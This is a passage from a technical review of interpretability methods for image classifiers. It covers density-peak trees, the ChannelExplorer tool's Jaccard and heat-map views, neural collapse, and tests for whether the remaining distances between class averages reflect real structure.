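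Doimo and colleagues arranged the peaks at the output in a tree. Two peaks are similar if the saddle between them, the region where they meet, has a high density of images. They built the tree with a variant of average linkage that gives both merged groups equal weight, whatever their size.

The thesis's description of the leaves covers 219 of the 229 peaks, excluding ten in which no class had more than 150 images. In those 219, the most common class in each peak made up 89.9% of the images on average. Each class had 300 images, so it could have more than 150 in only one peak. At least 81 of the 300 classes therefore had no peak that contained more than half of their images.

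The animal part of the tree first divides into mammals and other animals. Further down, dogs, reptiles, birds and insects are on separate branches, and similar dog breeds join at especially dense saddles. Doimo and colleagues find the agreement with the evolutionary tree astonishing, but they do not measure it. They attribute it to related animals having similar shapes, which leaves open whether the tree reflects appearance or meaning.

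This tree would be a good check on one made from class averages. Its branches depend on the saddles between peaks rather than class averages or labels, so an artificial midpoint like the apples' (2, 2) could not create them. If the two trees agreed, an analyst could be more confident that neighbouring profiles represent classes whose images are close together. If they disagreed about a class, its images might form several groups or overlap with those of another class. Even compact classes would produce some disagreement, because saddles depend on where two classes meet rather than on their centres, which the profiles describe. Agreement could not rule out shared influences such as similar backgrounds, since both trees would describe the same activations.

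Neither the 2020 paper nor the thesis reports this comparison. It would not be difficult, because Doimo and colleagues provide the heights of all peaks and saddles and the peak each image belongs to. An analyst could compute the class profiles for the same images and correlate the cophenetic distances of the two trees, using the classes that have their own peak.

### Networks that split or merge the classes

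Doimo's results for other networks suggest that averaging hides different things in each. These counts come from a version of the method that chooses the number of neighbours separately for each image:

| Network | Peaks at the output, for 300 classes | How the classes fit the peaks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (convolutional) | 280 | About 57,000 of the 90,000 images are mostly in large peaks with several classes |
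| ResNet-152 | 354 | Fewer peaks than in the transformer, but with more mixing of classes in each |
| Vision transformer | About 605 | More than 12,000 images are in small peaks of 50 to 200 images |

In VGG19, a class profile often represents part of a larger group that the network has not divided. In the transformer, a profile may average over several separate pieces of a class. The exact counts are weak evidence because they depend on the settings. For example, in ResNet-152's input layer, the version with a fixed number of neighbours found four peaks, and the flexible version found 49.

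iGPT, an image-generating network trained without labels, is a more extreme case. In its layer 20, about 35% of an image's nearest neighbours belonged to the same class, but the peaks did not match the 300 classes at all. An analyst could still compute 300 class profiles for that layer and cluster them, but the map would have one row per class only because the analyst, not the network, grouped the images by class.

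### ChannelExplorer

Density peaks show which images belong together but not which neurons are responsible. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) presents a program that compares individual images in any convolutional layer and shows their responses filter by filter. The paper calls each feature map a channel. A revised account of the program followed in 2026.

ChannelExplorer reduces each feature map to one number per image. By default, it takes the absolute values, drops those below a threshold and adds up the rest. Otsu's method sets the threshold to best divide the values into a low and a high group. For a feature map with the values 0, 1, 0, 9, 8 and −7 and a threshold of 5, the summary is 9 + 8 + 7 = 24. The user can choose the mean absolute value, the maximum or the square root of the summed squares instead. All of these methods pool the values within a feature map,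 but the program does not then average the results over the class.

The −7 counts as a strong response because the program normally takes the values before the activation function. A ReLU would turn it into zero before it reached the next layer. Two images with opposite responses can therefore look alike in ChannelExplorer even though the rest of the network receives different values for them. In the 2026 version, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues report that about 19% of the feature maps in InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier, contain negative values. However, they also report that taking the values after the activation function made no visible difference to the patterns in their examples.

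The program has three main views of a layer:

- The scatter plot shows each image as a point, placing images with similar summaries close together. Flattening many dimensions into two distorts the distances, so the program also computes clusters from the original summaries and draws outlines around them.
- The Jaccard view is a grid of similarities between individual images, arranged by class.
- The heat map has a row for each feature map and a column for each image. A filter that responds to a whole class produces an unbroken stripe across that class's columns.

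An unbroken stripe distinguishes a filter that responds to every image of a class from one that responds strongly to only some of them. The relevance score in Blocks also makes this distinction, but a class-by-neuron map cannot.

### How the Jaccard similarity works

For each image, the program selects the feature maps with the highest summaries. The user sets the share to select, η. If S_i is the set for image i and S_j the set for image j, their similarity is

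J_ij = |S_i ∩ S_j| / |S_i ∪ S_j|,

the number of feature maps in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose a layer has ten feature maps and η is 0.3, so each image has a set of three. If one image has the set {1, 2, 3} and another has {2, 3, 7}, they share two of four maps, and the similarity is 0.5. A larger η raises the similarity that two images would have by chance, so values from different settings are not comparable.

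Dark cells mean high similarity. If the cells between two classes are dark, the layer responds similarly to both, which Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues call inter-class confusion. If the cells within a class are light, its images activate different filters, which they call intra-class confusion. Neither term refers to errors, since the network might still classify every image correctly.

In the opening example, with one neuron selected per image, whole apples have a similarity of 1 with each other and 0 with cut apples, so the two groups are easy to tell apart. But keyboards, at (2, 1), also have a similarity of 1 with cut apples, because the measure compares only which neurons respond most strongly, not how strong those responses are.

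ChannelExplorer also builds a tree of classes from the average similarity over all pairs of images. In the example, apples would have an average similarity of 0.5 with both keyboards and tomatoes. Averaging the comparisons can therefore hide subclasses, as averaging the activations can. The program partly makes up for this by searching for clusters within each class.

### Separating the two kinds of confusion

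The clearest example comes from the last convolutional block of InceptionV3. With 10 images per class, the Jaccard view showed that bison were similar to oxen and ibexes to bighorn sheep. With 20 images per class, the scatter plot showed two clusters of oxen, one mostly of musk oxen and the other of bulls. Bison also formed two clusters, one in cold surroundings and one in hot, while cats, ibexes and bighorns did not split.

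A map of class averages could show the similarity between bison and oxen, but not the split within either class. The split among bison may have more to do with snow in the background than with the animals, which would be consistent with the background effects Bersch and colleagues measured.

Image selection might have exaggerated these splits. In the 2026 version, the program clusters a class's images and picks an example from each cluster, which ensures variety but can make a rare kind of image look as common as the usual one. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues did apply the distinction to the whole data set, dividing the two classes into four and retraining the network's last layer for 1,002 classes. Overall accuracy stayed the same, but four classes out of 1,002 barely affect the total, so this is little evidence of how well the network recognises the new subclasses.

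In a second example, the variation within a class came from wrong labels. Among 50 images labelled "tiger cat", a type of domestic cat, one cluster consisted of tigers. If a fifth of the images in the class were tigers, its profile would lie a fifth of the way from the average for real tiger cats to the average for tigers. A cluster map would then show the two classes as more similar than they are, without indicating that wrong labels were the cause.

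Both kinds of confusion can occur together. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues examined a network that classifies high-resolution photographs as real or artificially enlarged, a task that does not involve object classes. In this network, photographs of coral reefs differed considerably from one another but also resembled photographs of cliffs, and photographs of orangutans resembled those of Persian cats. The researchers suggest that the network responds to stony and furry textures, but they did not test this by changing the textures.

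ChannelExplorer tested the heat map's ranking of filters by removing the 74% of feature maps in one InceptionV3 layer that ranked lowest for separating the selected classes. The network's score on 50,000 images barely fell, from 0.500 to 0.498. This supports the idea that filters without clear stripes contribute little, but removing 74% at random would have been a useful control. Doimo found that the last hidden layer of a wide network can contain many neurons with nearly the same information, so random removal might also have done little harm.

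### The user evaluation

Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues tested the program with nine graduate students who had taken a deep learning course. In one-hour sessions, each student examined 25 images of white sharks, tiger sharks, Persian cats, Egyptian cats and African hunting dogs in InceptionV3.

All nine students identified the two sharks as the most similar pair of classes and the dogs as the least confused class. They disagreed about which class had the most internal variation. Five chose Persian cats and four chose white sharks. The grid may therefore make similarities between classes easier to see than variation within them, though five images per class is a small sample for judging variation.

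In another task, the students had to trace a confusing image back through the network and find the layer where the confusion became less noticeable. They all chose layers between the blocks "mixed6" and "mixed10", but none chose "mixed8". The 2025 version of the paper says their responses "widely varied", while the 2026 version describes a similar range of layers and takes this as evidence of stable reasoning. The 2025 version also says the program can identify only a range of possible faulty layers or filters, not the exact one.

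In the last task, the students looked for filters that didn't help classification. They all chose from the bottom half of the heat map, and removing those filters did not change the network's performance. But the program had already sorted the filters by how well they separated the classes, so this result depends heavily on the sorting. The evaluation also had no comparison group using a confusion matrix or a map of class averages, so it shows that trained users can work with the views, but not that they reach better conclusions than with simpler tools.

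### More than one profile per class

The number of images is the main practical limit. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues find the Jaccard view and the heat map hard to read beyond about 50 images, which is too few to show even one image from each of a hundred classes. Class averages avoid this limit, so analysts will still need them for an overview.

One compromise is to look for clusters within each class first and give each distinct cluster its own profile. In the opening example, whole apples would have the profile (0, 4) and join tomatoes at a distance of 1, while cut apples would have (4, 0) and join keyboards at 2.24. Splitting apples this way would add only one row to the map. The analyst would have to report how the clusters were chosen, because a method that splits classes too readily would add subclasses to the map that exist only by chance.

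## Fully trained networks: when all classes become equally distant

Comparing individual images helps an analyst decide whether a class average is a fair summary, but a map of fair averages can still be uninformative. If training continues for long enough, the activations for each class's images move close to their average, and the class averages approach equal distances from one another. The cells of a class-by-class map then have nearly the same colour, and the shape of the tree depends on very small differences.

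### Neural collapse

Training usually continues after a network classifies all its training images correctly, because the loss can still fall as the network assigns higher probabilities to the correct classes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late period and found four changes in the last hidden layer, which they call neural collapse:

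- The activations for the images of a class approach the class average.
- The centred class averages approach equal lengths and equal angles, with the angles as large as they can be for all pairs at once. For three classes, the averages form a triangle with equal sides, and for four, a regular tetrahedron.
- The class templates approach the same directions as the centred averages.
- The network increasingly chooses the class whose average is nearest to the image's activations.

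The third change makes templates a good substitute for centred class profiles, which they often are not in less thoroughly trained networks.

Papyan and colleagues trained three types of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They balanced the classes where necessary, for example by using 600 images per ImageNet class. For each combination of network type and dataset, they tried 10 learning rates on ImageNet or 25 on the other datasets, and kept the network with the lowest final test error. They trained 480 networks in total, for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets.

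To measure how equal the lengths were, the researchers divided their standard deviation by their mean. For the angles, they computed the cosine between every pair of centred averages, then measured how much the cosines varied and how far they were from the predicted value. All these measures fell during training, and the collapse continued well after the training error had practically reached zero.

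The extra training raised test accuracy in 18 of the 21 combinations, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points over all 21. But accuracy fell for two of the three ImageNet networks, so an analyst who maps a network from a long training run may not be mapping the most accurate version.

### What equal distances do to the map

The predicted cosine follows from the fact that centred averages add up to zero. Suppose there are K classes, and the centred averages all have length 1 and the same cosine c between every pair. The squared length of their sum is zero. It consists of K products of an average with itself, each equal to 1, and K(K − 1) products of two different averages, each equal to c:

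0 = K + K(K − 1)c, so c = −1/(K − 1).

Every cosine distance is therefore 1 − c = K/(K − 1), and every Euclidean distance is √(2 − 2c) = √(2K/(K − 1)). If the averages have a length other than 1, the Euclidean distances are multiplied by that length.

| Classes | Cosine | Angle | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° | 1.5 | 1.73 |
| 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° | 1.11 | 1.49 |
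| 100 | −0.010 | 90.6° | 1.01 | 1.42 |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.06° | 1.001 | 1.41 |

Any ten centred class averages of equal length have a mean pairwise cosine distance of 1.11, so only a narrow spread of pairwise distances around that value is evidence of collapse.

Single, complete and average linkage would all join the classes at the same height if the distances were exactly equal, and the merge order would depend only on how the software breaks ties. The cophenetic correlation would be undefined because its formula would divide by zero. In a real network, the distances differ slightly, so the algorithm builds an ordinary-looking tree from those differences.

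The colour scale can hide or exaggerate this problem. Suppose the distances between ten classes range from 1.10 to 1.12. If the scale starts at 0, the value on the diagonal, all the other cells look alike. If the analyst leaves out the diagonal and stretches the scale from 1.10 to 1.12, the same distances span the full range of colours and can form blocks that look like real clusters.

Skipping the centring step doesn't restore the differences in distance. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which training can place the activations anywhere. The uncentred averages in this model either form the arrangement described above or are all at right angles, depending on how strongly training penalises the constants in the output layer. For ten classes, the cosine distances would all be 1.11 in the first case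 and 1 in the second. The first case cannot occur in a ReLU layer, because its uncentred averages cannot have a negative cosine. If its averages are all at right angles, each neuron is active for at most one class.

### When classes stay unequal

*Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a study of language models, lists three conditions for complete collapse: the classes must be equally large, the labels must be free of noise, and the number of classes can exceed the number of dimensions in the layer by at most one. ResNet-18's last hidden layer has 512 neurons, so the averages of ImageNet's 1,000 classes cannot all be equally distant there.

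*CÆNL* (2026) summarises theoretical work on this situation for between d + 2 and 2d classes, where d is the number of dimensions. One way to fill the space is to put two classes at opposite ends of each axis. Opposite classes would then have a cosine distance of 2 and all other pairs a distance of 1, even if the opposite classes didn't differ especially in meaning.

Unequal class sizes also affect the map. According to the review in *Unpacking Softmax* (2025), the images of each class still approach their average, but the angles between the averages depend on the class sizes. If some classes have too few examples, their averages can merge into a single point. A cluster map would show these classes as a tight group, and an analyst might look for a shared meaning even though they are grouped only because they are rare. This is a risk for data like TIMIT, whose phoneme classes differ greatly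 in size. Retraining on equal numbers of examples would show whether the group depends on class size.

Even with suitable data, collapse is a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that it begins before the training error reaches zero and then increases gradually, and *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard training does not enforce it. An analyst therefore can't assume that an accurate network has collapsed.

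The map also depends on which images the analyst averages. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not show the same collapse on test images. A map of training images can therefore look flatter than a map of new images from the same classes, so the caption should identify the images used.

Labels with a built-in hierarchy can also prevent collapse. BioCLIP 2 learned to match images of organisms with text giving their biological classification. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports that the network did not collapse even after extensive training, and that images of the same species still varied in directions at right angles to the differences between species. Because the text already contains the hierarchy, a sensible tree of species derived from this network could reflect the labels as well as the images.

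*Hierarchical Neural Collapse Detection Transformer for Class Incremental Object Detection* (2025) fixes the target position of each class in advance, using a tree based on the meanings of the labels. A cluster map of such a network should reproduce the tree, but this would only confirm that the training had worked.

### Earlier layers

If the last hidden layer has collapsed, an earlier one might give a more informative map. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) measured collapse layer by layer in a fully connected network, VGG11 and ResNet-18, each trained on five image collections. They flattened the activations and averaged them over all training images of a class, so their averages are the same as Krug's class profiles.

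Most hidden layers showed some collapse, and it usually increased with depth. The images of a class moved closer together mainly in the early layers, and then their spread levelled off. The angles between the class averages kept becoming more equal through the whole network. A middle layer can therefore be the best case for a cluster map, because its classes can be compact enough for the averages to represent their images well while the distances between the averages still differ.

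CIFAR-100 was an exception, because the spread within its classes did not clearly decrease during training. For MNIST and the house numbers in SVHN, the nearest class average was enough to predict the network's answer in fairly early layers, but for CIFAR-100 it was enough only in the last ones. Parker and colleagues used only training images and a squared-error loss, which they chose partly because it produces stronger collapse. Their results may therefore overstate the collapse in ordinary networks.

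Theory doesn't guarantee that the distances steadily become equal either. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes earlier findings that progress can be uneven across layers, and that some deep models with penalties on large weights do better when their class averages span fewer dimensions. K equally distant points need K − 1 dimensions, so the distances between class averages in such a model would have to differ. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) built a network of links between neurons for each class and layer. Late in training, these class-specific networks continued to move apart and did not stay equally distant, even as the activations collapsed. Some structure may therefore remain visible in the relations between neurons after it has nearly disappeared from the averages.

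#### Similar classes that look like opposites

Unequal angles in the middle layers can be hard to interpret. In *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, Hoyt and Owen (2021) followed CIFAR-10 images through a 15-layer VGG network. For each class, they found the direction along which its images varied most. The directions for cars and trucks were almost parallel in the early layers and nearly at right angles later, but in two late layers the angle between the car images and the truck images appeared to be more than 90 degrees. They describe such angles as if the network were treating hard-to-separate classes as opposites.

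In the same network, cars and trucks were among the most frequently confused classes. Out of 1,000 test images per class, the network classified 26 trucks as cars and 19 cars as trucks. If the class averages behaved like the groups of images, a map based on centred cosine distance could place cars and trucks far apart in those layers because the network had learned to separate them. Hoyt and Owen did not compute distances between averages, so this is only a possibility, but it makes a large distance late in a network weak evidence that two classes look different.

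#### Layers and training time

In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) measured how well the class distances in an ImageNet classifier matched the distances in WordNet at different layers and stages of training. The match improved quickly in the first five epochs, peaked at a correlation of 0.6 in the top layers about halfway through training, and then declined. The match was always weaker in the lower layers.

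The decline fits neural collapse, which removes the relations between classes from the last layer. But Malashin and colleagues compared individual images instead of class averages, and they first reduced the activations to ten dimensions with UMAP, which distorts distances. They call their measure a cophenetic correlation, but it compares two tables of distances directly, without using a tree. The correlation might peak at a different time for a map of class averages.

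Malashin and colleagues also found that, in a ResNet-50, linear classifiers on the middle layers never matched those on the higher layers, even for three broad groups: animals, artefacts and everything else. Alsallakh and colleagues, by contrast, had found that early layers were enough to separate broad groups in AlexNet. The two studies used different networks and groups, so both results could be correct.

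Even when the training images have nearly collapsed, errors on new images may still fall mostly within the old groups. Papyan and colleagues argue that in a fully collapsed network, all pairs of classes should be equally prone to confusion. But Malashin and colleagues' finished ResNet-50, trained in the ordinary way, put 97.7% of validation images in the correct one of the three groups, compared with 87.6% for random groups of the same sizes. It evidently confused related classes much more often than unrelated ones. A flat map of training images would not show this, so a confusion matrix would be more informative.

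### Whether small differences carry information

The remaining differences could be noise left over from training or could reflect real similarities between images. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* by training networks on labels that did not match the content of the images.

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They then trained a ResNet-18 to recognise only the pairs. By the usual measures, the activations in its last hidden layer collapsed into five groups, one for each pair. They then drew a heat map of the average squared distance between the activations for images from the ten original classes.

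If the labels alone determined the activations, an airplane would be as close to a dog as to another airplane. The heat map instead showed shorter distances within the original classes, even at the end of training. This means that the averages of the merged classes were still different. If D_ij is the average squared distance between the images of classes i and j, and D_ii and D_jj are the averages within each class, the squared distance between the two class averages is

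‖p_i − p_j‖² = D_ij − (D_ii + D_jj) / 2.

For example, if D_ij is 0.05 and the average within each class is 0.03, the class averages are √0.02 ≈ 0.14 apart. This distance is tiny compared with the distances between different labels, but it isn't zero. The difference between the original classes also remained after 1,000 epochs.

Yang and colleagues tried to use these differences to recover the ten classes without their labels. They reduced the activations to two dimensions and split each of the five groups into two clusters. They then used the clusters as labels to train a linear classifier on the network's activations. The classifier identified the ten original classes in the test images with more than 93% accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on the correct labels. The researchers needed to know that each group contained two classes, and they matched the clusters to the class names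 in whichever way gave the best score.

A second experiment is closer to a normal cluster map, in which every class has its own label. Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR-10 class in two and trained a network on the resulting 20 labels. Early in training, the heat map showed ten groups instead of 20. At the end, the halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes, though less clearly, so training the network to separate all 20 labels had not removed the similarity. But two random halves of the same class are as similar as classes can be, so this doesn't show that the weaker similarity between cats and dogs would survive.

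In a further test on CIFAR-100, the researchers trained a network on the 20 official groups of related classes. It mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but separated bicycles and motorcycles from buses and trains. When the researchers grouped the classes at random, the original classes were much easier to tell apart. The remaining differences therefore partly reflected how different the images were.

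These results don't apply to every network. Yang and colleagues found the hidden structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength depended on the training settings. When Hoyt and Owen studied a ResNet-50 on clothing images, bags with a clearly raised handle and other bags formed two separate clusters up to layer 49, had connected by layer 91, and seemed to have merged by the end.

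Where subclasses do survive, they may differ from one training run to the next. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) looked for clusters within broad classes such as "ball". The clusters from two runs of the same network matched the subclasses about equally well overall but grouped the images very differently, so similar scores do not mean that two networks have learned the same groups.

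### Telling structure from noise

An analyst can check a tree by randomly splitting each class's images into two halves, computing class profiles for each half, and comparing the resulting trees. A branch that appears in only one tree is probably due to the choice of images.

In a collapsed network, this test is easy to pass. Suppose the images of a class typically lie 0.1 from their average. The average of 2,500 images is then accurate to about 0.1/√2,500 = 0.002, so differences as small as 0.01 between distances can appear in both halves. These differences could still be an accident of how this particular network learned.

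An analyst can test for such accidents by retraining the network from different random starting weights. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, 2020) found that changing only the starting weights substantially changed activations in the middle and higher layers, although the networks classified images about equally well. The paper's explanation is that training does not fully determine how individual examples are arranged within categories. Class averages might be more stable than individual examples, but an analyst would have to retrain the network to find out.

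To compare two trees, the analyst can correlate their cophenetic distances, the heights at which each pair of classes first joins. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses this measure to check whether groups of methods for tracing a language model's behaviour to its training data stay the same across models and tasks. It works equally well for classes. Suppose four networks, trained from different starting weights, give these trees for the classes A, B, C and D:

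| Network | First join | Second join | Last join | Correlation with network 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with B at 1.300 | C with D at 1.320 | 1.345 | 1 |
| 2 | A with B at 1.310 | C with D at 1.330 | 1.340 | 0.98 |
| 3 | A with C at 1.300 | B with D at 1.320 | 1.345 | −0.45 |
| 4 | All joins at 1.333 | – | – | Undefined |

Networks 1 and 2 group the classes almost identically, even though the heights of their joins all fall within a range of 0.045. Networks 1 and 3 have joins at exactly the same heights but group the classes differently. A narrow range of heights is therefore a reason to doubt the groups, but it isn't enough to determine whether they are real.

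With so few classes, even a high correlation can occur by chance. The analyst can estimate how often this happens by shuffling the class names in one tree many times and recomputing the correlation each time. *Emergence of Symbols in Neural Networks for Semantic Understanding and Communication* (2023) applied a related test to the codes a network developed for its classes. It correlated the joins in a tree of the codes with the distances between the class names in a language model's word vectors, then repeated the calculation 1,000 times with shuffled codes.

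A single correlation also doesn't identify which branches are reliable. *Entropy measures as indicators of connectivity paths in the human brain* (2025) shows how to test each group in a tree of brain regions. It randomly resampled its 153 people 500 times, allowing repeats, and rebuilt the tree each time. It then counted how often each pair of regions in the same cluster stayed together. An analyst could resample the images within each class in the same way, or count how often two classes stay together across retrained networks. If cats and dogs share a branch in 19 of 20 networks but cats and frogs in only 6, the first branch is much more reliable.

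No one seems to have published a class-level cluster map of a collapsed network with both split-half and retraining checks. The closest precedents for the retraining check are Sejnowski and Rosenberg's three NETtalk trees and Bersch and colleagues' ten ImageNet classifiers, though those classifiers also differed in architecture.

At a minimum, an analyst can print the smallest and largest distances between different classes beside the colour scale, along with K/(K − 1) if the map uses centred cosine distance. A reader who sees a range of 1.10 to 1.12 for ten classes will then know that the classes are almost equally distant, however distinct the blocks look.
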